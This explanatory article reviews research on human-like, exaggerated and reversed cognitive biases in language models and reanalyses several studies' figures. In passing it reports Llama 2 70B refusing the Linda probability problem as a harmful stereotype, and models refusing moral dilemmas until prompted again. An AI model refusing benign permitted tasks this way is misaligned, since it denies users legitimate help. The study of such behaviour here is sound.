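# Reversed and exaggerated human cognitive biases in language models

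## What is a reversed or exaggerated bias, and how is it measured?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgments or choices from a stated norm, such as logic, probability theory or consistency across equivalent wordings. Psychologists have studied these biases in people since the early 1970s, mostly with short written problems. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same problems to large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. The models sometimes err as people do, sometimes err further in the same direction (an exaggerated bias) and sometimes err in the opposite direction (a reversed bias). Classifying a result this way requires a norm, a human figure for comparison and some simple arithmetic, and there can be mistakes in any of the three.

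### A human bias and its norm

In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Only 28% took the gamble. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% took the gamble. Psychologists call such a shift a framing effect.

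The relevant norm is invariance, which Tversky and Kahneman defined in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) roughly as the requirement that different descriptions of the same choice problem yield the same preference. Invariance doesn't favour either option, so someone who gambles under both wordings satisfies it, as does someone who gambles under neither.

The effect has mostly held up, though perhaps not at its original size. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in FORRT's replication atlas, lists four successful replications of the 1981 paper. One of them, from 2014, repeated the disease problem and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations. The original gap of 50 percentage points converts to a d of about 1.16, so the later effect was about half as large (at most about 29 points). Joe and Leif (2013),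 in *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, tested whether a quirk of language produces the effect and found that it survives precise wording. The political scientist Brian Gaines failed to reproduce it during the COVID pandemic, though other researchers succeeded at around the same time. Because estimates of the human effect vary, whether a model's bias looks exaggerated can depend on which estimate it is compared with.

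### How a chat model is made

Developers start by training a base model only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of instructions and good answers. In preference fine-tuning, human or AI raters compare answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. A chat model has gone through instruction tuning and, usually, preference fine-tuning. Some models, called reasoning models, are trained further to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) think it likely that human biases enter through this training, since people write the text, devise the instructions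 and give the feedback.

### Five outcomes and a signed effect

When researchers give a human task to a model, there are five things they might find:

- the same bias, in the human direction and no larger than in people;
- an exaggerated bias, in the human direction and larger;
- no bias;
- a reversed bias, a departure from the norm in the direction opposite to the human one;
- an error that people do not make.

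A signed effect separates most of these. For the disease problem, take the share of risky choices under the "die" wording and subtract the share under the "saved" wording. The students of 1981 score 78 − 28 = +50 points. The order of subtraction is a convention, chosen so that the human effect comes out positive. The models in this table and their numbers are invented:

| Invented model | Risky choices, "saved" | Risky choices, "die" | Signed effect | Outcome |
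|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 76% | +46 | Same bias |
| B | 4% | 96% | +92 | Exaggerated |
| C | 85% | 85% | 0 | Absent |
| D | 70% | 30% | −40 | Reversed |
| E | 30% | 30% | 0 | Error people do not make |

Model C gambles far more than people do under the "saved" wording, and its effect is 50 points below theirs, but it isn't reversed. Its choices don't depend on the description, which is all that invariance requires. The direction of an effect depends on which side of the norm it falls, and the norm here is zero. The human figure is used only to judge size. Model E also scores zero, but suppose that 40% of its answers under each wording name a third programme that wasn't in the problem. The signed effect doesn't measure this, so somebody has to read the answers to find it.

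Some tasks cannot show a reversed bias. In the Linda problem, people read about an outspoken woman who cares about social justice, and many judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When there are only two options, the opposite of the human answer is the correct answer, not a reversed bias.

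Whether a model's bias looks weaker than the human one can depend on which prompts are compared. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, gave the disease problem to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They varied the number of people at risk and the fraction that the safe programme would save, and they put the risky option under each label and in each position, which made 704 prompts. Overall, GPT-3 chose the gamble in 45.4% of cases under the "saved" wording and 74.1% under the "die" wording. This effect of +28.7 looks weaker than the human bias, but the students saw only a safe programme that saves one third. In the prompts where it saved less than half, GPT-3 chose the gamble in 11.3% and 60.0% of cases, an effect of +48.7, which is almost exactly the 1981 figure and well above the 2014 one. Where it saved more than half, GPT-3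 mostly chose the gamble under both wordings, and the effect shrank to +9.4.

A score can also be negative by chance. With 100 independent answers per wording and shares near one half, the standard error of the signed effect is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), about 7 points, so a score of −8 is no evidence of a reversal. Asking the same question a thousand times reduces this error, but it only measures the model's behaviour on that one question. Kraishan (2026) therefore treats the test item, rather than the single answer, as the unit of evidence in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*.

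Dropping the sign of a bias score can make random answers look biased. Malberg and colleagues scored 20 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on 30 biases, using a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was positive for most biases but strongly negative for two, the status-quo bias and the disposition effect (people's habit of selling winning investments and keeping losing ones). They also scored a program that picks answers at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its average absolute score was 0.54, against 0.36 for the real models, so it would rank as the most biased on the unsigned measure.

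A bias can also appear reversed because of how the score is calculated. Malberg and colleagues subtract the answer to the manipulated version of an item from the answer to the neutral version, then multiply by +1 or −1, depending on the item, so that a positive score means a human-like bias. Kraishan gave 30 of their items to seven newer models (variants of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3) and reported a reversed framing effect in all seven, whereas the older models had averaged +0.41 on framing. But Kraishan's published formula subtracts in the opposite order and keeps the benchmark's multiplier, which would give a human-like shift a negative score. The newer models may really behave differently, or the formula may have produced the reversal. It is better not to count this result as a reversed bias until someone rescores the answers with a single formula.

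### Leaning answers and balanced wording

Models can also have a response bias, which is a tendency to favour one answer word, label, position or end of a scale regardless of the question. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 judge pairs of texts twice, swapping the order the second time. It chose the text in the first position both times in 20.0% of pairs, and the text in the second position both times in 4.2%. Random choice would give 25% for each, so the evidence of bias is the gap between the two figures.

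If a lean adds equally to both shares in a signed effect, the subtraction removes it. Yes-or-no questions are harder to interpret when researchers ask them in only one form, because a "no" may express an opinion or just a preference for the word. Researchers can address this with balanced wording, which means asking the same question in two forms, such as "Is this fee fair?" and "Is this fee unfair?" The same opinion then calls for "yes" in one form and "no" in the other.

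Let c be the true rate of agreement that the fee is fair, and r the lean towards "no". Then:

- share of "no" to "Is this fee fair?" = (1 − c) + r
- share of "no" to "Is this fee unfair?" = c + r

Adding the two gives 1 + 2r, because c cancels. Their average is therefore ½ + r, and subtracting one half leaves r.

Suppose a model answers "no" to the first question 55% of the time and to the second 85% of the time. The average is 0.70, so r = 0.20. The second line then gives c = 0.85 − 0.20 = 0.65. A researcher who asked only whether the fee was fair would see 45% "yes" and report that the model mostly finds it unfair, but after correction the model favors "fair" 65% of the time.

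A negative r means a lean towards "yes". The method assumes that the lean is equally strong in both forms and that the two forms are true opposites. The second assumption is false if a fee can be neither fair nor unfair. The method can also be inaccurate near the ends of the scale. With c = 0.90 and r = 0.20, the second share would be 110%, but it cannot exceed 100%, so the formula gives a lean of 0.15 instead of 0.20.

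### The first tests on models

Early work found that GPT-3 often made the same mistakes as people. Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave it twelve classic problems. It answered six correctly and made the typical human mistake on the other six, including the Linda problem. It also showed three of six known biases in choices between gambles. For instance, it assigned a probability of 0.28 to choosing an 80% chance of winning $4,000 over a sure $3,000, but 0.69 when the same sums were losses. Binz and Schulz count this kind of shift as a framing effect. The disease problem is slightly different because it describes the same outcomes in two ways, while winning and losing $4,000 are different outcomes.

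GPT-3's answers became less human-like when the problems were slightly edited. One of the twelve problems concerns a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. When Binz and Schulz asked for the probability that the cab involved was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In a logic puzzle about four cards, it chose the correct two, but failed to do so when they listed the cards in a different order. They suspected contamination, meaning that the training data probably included the well-known versions of the problems or texts discussing them. GPT-3 might therefore have been reproducing human-like answers from its training data.

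Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, took this further with seven models, mostly of 2023. They took logic and probability as their norm and gave each model twelve tasks, ten times each. They then sorted the wrong answers into those that match a known human bias and those that do not. Their published shares work out at these counts, out of 120 answers per model:

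| Model | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40 | 26 | 53 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 97 | 5 | 18 | 0 |
| Bard | 71 | 10 | 39 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 15 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 26 | 20 | 73 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 29 | 4 | 84 | 3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 0 | 46 | 50 |

Of the 419 wrong answers, 80 (19%) were errors that humans typically make. The rest included arithmetic mistakes, contradictions and correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Most of Llama 2 70B's missing answers were refusals. For example, it refused to answer the Linda problem, calling it a harmful stereotype. GPT-4 made few errors, humanlike or not, and some human biases no longer appeared in its answers.

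The 19% depends on how one codes the answers. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant has picked one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant may switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, but people commonly think it makes no difference. Llama 2 7B also gave this answer, after writing that staying loses and switching wins. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi classified the error as not human-like because of that reasoning. Someone who looked only at the final answer might well have classified it as human-like.

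Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also found that the same model could answer the same task correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next. They used the models' default settings, as most users do. Binz and Schulz could not have seen this variation in their twelve problems because they set GPT-3's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. A single answer to a famous problem is therefore weak evidence about a model, whichever of the five outcomes it seems to fit.

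Researchers have since tested many more models, though with other tasks. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models on eight biases and found answers consistent with the bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of instances. Human-like answers therefore did not disappear with the models of 2023. But these percentages are not signed effects. To distinguish an exaggerated bias from an ordinary one, or either from chance, we would need to know how often a model would have given the same answer in a neutral version of the task.

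## Do chat models favour inaction more than people do?

In moral dilemmas, four chat models from about 2024 favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people barely do. These results come from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which compared models and people on the same dilemmas.

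Omission bias is the human tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting, or to prefer inaction for that reason. A standard example is a parent who refuses a vaccine because it might hurt the child, even though the disease is more likely to. Spranca, Minsk and Baron documented the bias in 1991. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring and reducing such biases in language models, groups it with status-quo bias, a preference for the current state of affairs, but credits Ritov and Baron with separating the two experimentally in 1992. When things will change unless somebody steps in, omission bias favours letting the change happen, while status-quo bias favours stopping it.

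### The experiments of 2025

In Study 1, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models answered 22 problems. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen of the problems were moral dilemmas, including one about medically assisted suicide, in which the option with the best overall consequences conflicted with a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicted with the good of a group, such as deciding whether to save water in a drought. Some prompts asked the model for advice, and others asked it to answer as a participant would.

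In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and they preferred it more strongly than the participants did. Dolan reports that they preferred inaction whether or not the action broke a moral rule. This counts against the explanation that they were just obeying moral rules, which acting would break in many classic dilemmas. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than the participants.

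Study 2 compared the models with 474 people on reworded versions of the dilemmas, to see whether answers stayed the same when the question was logically equivalent. Study 3 had 491 participants and used everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheung and colleagues preregistered both studies, meaning that they fixed their plans before collecting data. The models again favoured inaction in both, and they also leaned towards "no". (A fourth study links both tendencies to fine-tuning.)

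GPT-4o was the only model that did not lean towards "no" in Study 2 of an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*. In the published abstract, Cheung and colleagues attribute the lean to "most" models.

### Separating inaction from the word "no"

A model that answers "no" to "Do you report your colleague?" may be biased towards inaction or towards the word "no". To tell these biases apart, researchers need to vary which option requires an action independently of which answer word stands for it.

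404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the problem with the example of someone who hates a job that benefits many others. "Do you quit?" and "Do you stay?" offer the same two options. Staying is the altruistic choice and requires no action either way, so switching questions changes only whether "yes" or "no" means staying. To change which option requires action, we have to change what happens if you do nothing. We could extend the example by supposing that you have already handed in your notice and will leave on Friday unless you withdraw it, so that staying requires action.

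Let a be the share of answers in favour of staying when no lean is at work, i the lean towards inaction, and n the lean towards "no". If the leans simply add up, the four questions give:

| Situation | Question | Staying requires | Answer that means staying | Share that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You hold the job | Do you quit? | No action | "No" | a + i + n |
| You hold the job | Do you stay? | No action | "Yes" | a + i − n |
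| You have given notice | Do you withdraw it? | Action | "Yes" | a − i − n |
| You have given notice | Do you let it stand? | Action | "No" | a − i + n |

Averaging the first two rows cancels n and leaves a + i. Averaging the last two leaves a − i, so i is half the difference between these averages. Similarly, n is half the result of subtracting the average of the two rows in which "yes" means staying from the average of the two in which "no" does.

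Suppose the four shares are 90%, 70%, 30% and 50%. The first pair averages 80% and the second 40%, so i is half the gap, or 20 points. The "no" rows average 70% and the "yes" rows 50%, so n is 10 points. A researcher who asked only "Do you quit?" and "Do you withdraw it?" would see 90% and 30% and estimate the preference for inaction at 30 points, but 10 of those points come from a preference for the word "no". As with balanced wording in general, this calculation becomes unreliable when shares approach 0 or 100%.

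### How large the two effects were

According to 404 Media, the four models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time on average when it required none. People chose it about half the time in both cases. The signed effect is therefore about +49 points for the models and close to zero for people. If all four models count equally in the average, each chose the altruistic option at least 97% of the time when it required no action, because their shortfalls from 100% add up to only 3 points. The models' true preference for inaction may be even stronger than 49 points suggests, since the 99.25% figure has almost no room to rise.

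These numbers also qualify the finding that the models are more altruistic than people. They were more altruistic when helping meant doing nothing, but about as altruistic as people when helping took an action.

404 Media illustrates the lean towards "no" with a case in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The choice can be worded as "Do you leave the meeting to help?" or "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" Someone who answers "no" to both has decided to stay under the first wording and to leave under the second, although the situation is the same. Someone with purely a preference for inaction would answer "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. In the everyday dilemmas, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the models, or roughly two to seven times as large.

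404 Media also paraphrases these questions as "AITA for doing X?" and "AITA if I don't do X?" (AITA is the forum's abbreviation of its name). Questions in exactly that form would not be opposites, because if both courses are acceptable, "no" is the right answer to each. The human results make this somewhat less of a concern, since people who didn't read the questions as opposites should also have answered "no" to both, and they seldom did.

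The models' preference for inaction in moral dilemmas is an exaggerated human bias. Their lean towards "no" fits better under errors that people rarely or never make, and Cheung and colleagues treat it as absent in people. That classification is open to question because the 4.6-point figure for people is given without a sign. A small human lean towards "yes" would make the models' lean a reversal, and one towards "no" would make it an exaggeration. The altruism result is harder to classify than the headline claim suggests. Whether an option required action made almost no difference to people's choices in those problems, so there was no human bias for the models to exaggerate, even though omission bias is well known in people elsewhere.

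Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models from the same period and found a strongly negative average status-quo score, which is evidence against a general bias towards the status quo. Their items were mostly not moral dilemmas, so this result and the preference for inaction in moral dilemmas can both be true.

### Whether newer models still lean towards "no"

Some chat models favour inaction more than people do, but not all. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on the dilemmas from the 2025 study, most of them reused word for word. Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action, then changed only the word "approve" to "oppose", and also swapped the order of "yes" and "no" in the instructions. Scores range from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to +1, for one that always answers "yes".

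Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning switched off scored −0.91, a stronger lean than any in the 2025 figures. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and the rest from a preference for whichever answer came last in the instructions. The estimate is less reliable because Huang could decode complete sets of answers for fewer than half of the planned comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.74. But Claude Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes", scoring +0.07 and +0.12 in two settings, and GPT-5.6-Luna stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 however much reasoning Huang requested.

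A model can score near zero and still lean towards one answer. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters and balanced their order, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning still preferred the affirmative verdict, by +0.42. That preference shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, with intervals that included zero, when Huang swapped the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues had done, instead of only the verb. So most of the chat models tested in 2025 tended to answer no, but this isn't true of chat models in general. Huang's scores concern the form of the answer, so they don't show whether the newer models still favour inaction itself.

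### Is it wrong for an adviser to favour inaction?

An adviser who recommends leaving the meeting under one wording and staying under another, with nothing else changed, is inconsistent by anyone's standards. But a preference for inaction is a bias only under some moral theories, and philosophers disagree about which theories are right. If only outcomes matter, equal harms call for equal judgments, regardless of who or what causes them. On many rule-based views, causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, so someone who holds such a view can favour inaction in both versions of a dilemma without contradiction.

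Caution also makes sense for an adviser who knows little about the case, because the existing situation can carry information. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that advises going ahead with an operation if it is already scheduled, but advises against scheduling the same operation if it isn't. They regard this as a bias, since the patient's condition is the same. But surgeons don't schedule operations at random. Suppose that half of all patients need the operation, and that surgeons schedule it for 80% of those who need it and 20% of those who don't. Then a scheduled operation is the right choice 80% of the time, and so is leaving an unscheduled patient alone. An adviser with no other information does best by leaving the schedule unchanged. Another reason for caution is that actions can be harder to undo than delays.

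I don't think ignorance explains the 2025 results, though.

 

Limited information does not explain the models' stronger preference for inaction, because the human participants read the same short descriptions. The role of adviser does not explain it either, because Dolan reports the same biases across prompting methods, and some of the prompts asked the model to answer as a participant. And when a dilemma states both outcomes, a reader can infer much less from the default than from a surgeon's schedule.

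An adviser with few facts could also decline to choose, but experimenters usually don't allow this. Lee and colleagues told their models not to refuse, abstain or hedge. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet refused a dilemma, the researchers sent a standard follow-up asking it to pick an option. Forced answers may therefore overstate how readily a model would recommend inaction to a real user. Huang let models answer in their own words, and they committed to a course of action in 97.5% of their answers, but Huang had also told them that they had to decide.

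The practical worry is that the models consistently favour inaction. A cautious friend gives bad advice when someone should report a crime or step into a fight, and a widely used model would give the same bad advice to everyone who asks. We don't know how much harm this does. As Maier told Dolan, the 2025 experiments measured the models' advice but not its effect on the people who receive it.

### A larger test: *OMIT the Action*

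Lee and colleagues object that there were only 13 pairs of dilemmas in the 2025 set, all of which set consequences against rules. They add that the dilemmas came from studies of people, with no explicit procedure for finding cases likely to reveal the bias, and that the work covered few model families and did not try to reduce the bias. The small number of dilemmas is the most serious of these problems for comparing models, since repeating a question does not make up for having few questions.

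Lee and colleagues built their own test from 680 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas in MoralChoice, a 2023 dataset by Scherrer and colleagues. GPT-5 rewrote the dilemmas as pairs with the same two outcomes but opposite defaults. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend who knows how to euthanize it waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. If the driver does nothing, the deer keeps suffering in the first version and dies in the second. Lee and colleagues didn't let a boss or commander take the friend's role, because a model might then answer "no" out of deference.

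This produced 657 usable pairs. GPT-4.1 mini then answered each pair five times, in the roles of a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist (who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject). Lee and colleagues kept only the 218 pairs in which at least one of these personas favoured the same outcome in both versions and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite outcome.

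They tested eight models on these pairs and later added five more, without any persona. "No" to both questions counts as omission bias, "yes" to both as action bias, and one of each as a consistent choice:

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
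| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

Random answers would put 25% in each of the first two columns, so the gap between them is more informative than either column alone. Ten of the 13 models answered "no" both times more often than "yes" both times, most by a wide margin. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 show the opposite pattern, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a real exception, with about 47 double "yes" answers against 13 double "no" answers. On these dilemmas it leans the opposite way from human omission bias, so it may have a reversed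 bias.

It is only a candidate, because "no" means inaction in both versions of every dilemma, a flaw that affects every row. In the job example, Lee and colleagues asked "Do you quit?" and "Do you withdraw it?" but neither of the other two questions, so their measure combines the lean towards inaction with the lean towards "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash may lean towards intervening or towards saying "yes". GPT-4o, the model without a "no" lean in the earlier version of the 2025 paper, has the lowest rate of double "no" answers, which weakly suggests that the word matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests the opposite, since it answered "no" to nearly everything in Huang's approve-or-oppose questions but to both questions in only 17.9% of these pairs. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the dilemmas and the questions differ.

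The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues chose the dilemmas. Across the first eight models, the average rate of double "no" answers was about 30% on the selected pairs, 17% on a random sample from all 657 and 12% on a sample of the rejected ones. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement among the personas identifies the cases where omission bias appears. Huang's results suggest a less specific explanation. Models leaned most towards a particular word or position in dilemmas where they were close to undecided, and disagreement among the personas may just pick out such dilemmas. Under either explanation, the 30% rate applies to contested cases, not to moral questions in general.

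*OMIT the Action* has no human sample, so it can't show that any of these models favours inaction more than people do. The evidence for that still comes from the 2025 study of four models.

### Attempts to reduce the bias with prompts

Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts on the first eight models. One asked the model to think step by step. Another had it give a tentative answer, argue against it and then answer again. A third asked it to imagine the same situation with the default reversed before giving a final answer. The last had it state a general moral principle first and then apply it. The averages were:

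| Prompt | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| Argue against a tentative answer | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| Imagine the default reversed | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |
| State a principle first | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |

Thinking step by step halved the double "no" answers, but a rise in double "yes" answers offset much of this drop, so the share of inconsistent pairs fell only from about 36% to 28%. For Gemma 3 12B, double "no" answers fell from 55.0% to 9.6%, while double "yes" answers rose from 0.9% to 23.4%.

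Asking models for a principle looks worse than asking them to think step by step, mainly because of Llama 3.1 8B, whose double "no" rate rose from 49.1% to 89.6% when it was asked for a principle. Without this model, the principle prompt gives consistent answers 76.4% of the time on average, slightly more than the 74.2% for thinking step by step.

The two prompts that made matters worse both ask for a tentative answer early on. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that starts with "no" then justifies it, whereas one that starts from a principle can apply the same judgment to both versions. Their check of the step-by-step answers only partly supports this. Of 517 pairs that had received two "no" answers, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to two "yes" answers. A moral principle appeared in the reasoning for 60.7% of the pairs that became consistent, but also for 61.6%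 of those that changed to two "yes" answers.

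## Do models agree with and believe statements as readily as people do?

Most of the models tested on moral dilemmas in 2025 leaned towards "no", whereas people who answer surveys lean towards "yes". Acquiescence is survey researchers' term for the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. Someone who would answer "bad" when asked whether the weather is good or bad may still say "yes" when asked whether it is good. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% and mentions one possible explanation, that people don't like to contradict the supposed authority behind the questionnaire.

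It isn't clear how to compare a model with that 10%. If the figure is the gap between the share of people who agree with a statement and the share who reject its opposite, it includes the lean towards "yes" twice, so the balanced-wording arithmetic would give a lean of only 5 points.

### Braun's experiment

Braun tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o on nine tasks, all with two possible answers. Seven were in English and came from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. A German task and a Polish one asked whether contract clauses were void or abusive. Some of the English tasks need hardly any law, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. For that task, the five wordings were roughly these:

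- neutral: is this sentence a "Definition" or "Other"?
- yes/no: is the sentence defining a term?
- agree: do you agree that it is?
- negated: don't you agree that it is?
- disagree: do you disagree that it is?

The models had to answer in one word. Acquiescent models would say "yes" under the second and third wordings more often than they chose the first option, "Definition", under the neutral one. In English, Braun found the reverse. Under the yes/no wording, all five models answered "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral wording. "No" answers also seemed to increase in four of the five models under the "disagree" wording, where "no" means that the sentence is a definition. Braun concluded that in English the models are biased towards the word "no" rather than towards agreeing or disagreeing. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

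### Counting the "no" answers again

Braun's published counts don't support this conclusion. For the "disagree" wording, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second neutral option (B). But a "no" here means not disagreeing that the sentence is a definition, which matches the first neutral option (A). GPT-4o gave 1,476 "no" answers, which is 17% more than its 1,265 choices of B but 31% fewer than its 2,129 choices of A. With the correct comparison, to A, "no" answers fall in all five models, by 31% to 85%.

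The neutral wording is a poor baseline. Option A was correct for 49.5% of the English items, but the models chose it for 52% to 88% of them. One task asked whether a clause stops a party from soliciting the other side's customers. Under the neutral wording, all five models answered "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, though only half of the clauses were restrictive. When Braun asked for "yes" or "no" instead, the models got 79 to 82 of the 84 right. Answers meaning "no" rose from zero to about half because the models answered more accurately, not because of a bias toward the word.

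Balanced wording avoids the baseline problem. Applied to the "agree" and "disagree" questions in Braun's counts for the 3,394 English items, it gives:

| Model | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | Average | Lean, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9% | 41.0% | 36.9% | 13.1 towards "yes" |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58.3% | 21.6% | 40.0% | 10.0 towards "yes" |
| Gemma 2 27B | 24.7% | 47.3% | 36.0% | 14.0 towards "yes" |
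| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.0% | 7.9% | 35.0% | 15.0 towards "yes" |
| GPT-4o | 58.2% | 43.5% | 50.9% | 0.9 towards "no" |

Four of the models lean towards "yes", and GPT-4o barely leans. On these figures, the four have the human bias, perhaps exaggerated. In Polish, the same calculation shows all five models leaning towards "yes", with averages from 19% to 47%. In German, the results are mixed, with averages from 33% to 57%.

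This depends on Braun having labelled the "disagree" answers correctly, which is in some doubt because his text says he inverted these answers before counting them, but his detailed results match the uninverted counts. If the labels were reversed, the averages would be 46%, 68%, 39%, 77% and 57%, in the order of the table, and three of the five models would lean towards "no". But GPT-4o would then have answered only 4 of the 84 customer clauses correctly under "disagree", compared with 77 under "agree". With the labels as printed, it answered 80 correctly under "disagree", which is much more plausible.

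### Did the models misread "disagree"?

The balanced-wording method also assumes that a model understands both questions, and some of these models apparently didn't. With the "agree" wording, all five models answered 72% to 82% of the English items correctly. With the "disagree" wording, GPT-4o scored 72% and Gemma 63%, but the other three scored between 48% and 51%, no better than guessing.

On the definition task, three models seem to have treated "disagree" as "agree". Asked whether it disagreed, Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" for 56% of the sentences that were definitions and 22% of those that weren't. The figures were 97% and 67% for Mistral, and 76% and 36% for Gemma. GPT-4o correctly answered "yes" less often for definitions (19%) than for non-definitions (61%). Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" about 98% of the time whether or not the sentence was a definition.

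Misreading could explain the apparent preference for "yes" in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma. If a model has no preference for either word but sometimes overlooks the "dis", equally often for true and false statements, its share of "no" answers to "disagree" must fall between its shares of "no" and "yes" answers to "agree". For Llama 3.1 8B, that range is 33% to 67%, and the observed share is 41%. Gemma's 47% is also within its range. Mistral's share is 22%, below its range of 42% to 58%, and Llama 3.3 70B's is 8%, below its range of 38% to 62%. These two models probably do favour "yes" under this wording, unless they misread the question mainly when the statement was true.

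Some evidence supports Braun's side. Mistral, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o answered "no" to 58% to 62% of the "agree" questions, when about 50% would have been correct. But roughly four fifths of their wrong "no" answers came from one task, which asked whether a clause caps a party's liability. The labels in that task count a time limit on claims as a cap, which is an unusual use of the word, so those answers may just reflect a different definition.

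Braun's counts show one consistent effect in the same direction as in people. All five models said "yes" more often to "Don't you agree...?" than to "Do you agree...?", by 4 to 8 points. Braun considers the negated form ambiguous, and a "yes" to it can indeed be hard to interpret.

### Yes-saying in older and newer models

An earlier study, *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2024), used this kind of leading question and mostly found the human pattern. It took 176 two-option opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, reworded each one to suggest the first option (for example, "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now...?"), and collected 50 answers to each version. Opinion questions are closer to what survey researchers study in people than legal classification is.

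The nine models were variants of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Six chose the suggested option significantly more often after the change, by 2 to 19 points. Llama 2 13B chose it 12 points less often, and two small chat models showed no significant change. Acquiescence was one of the more human-like results among the five biases the paper covers, although the paper is known for its general conclusion that models fail to reproduce human response biases.

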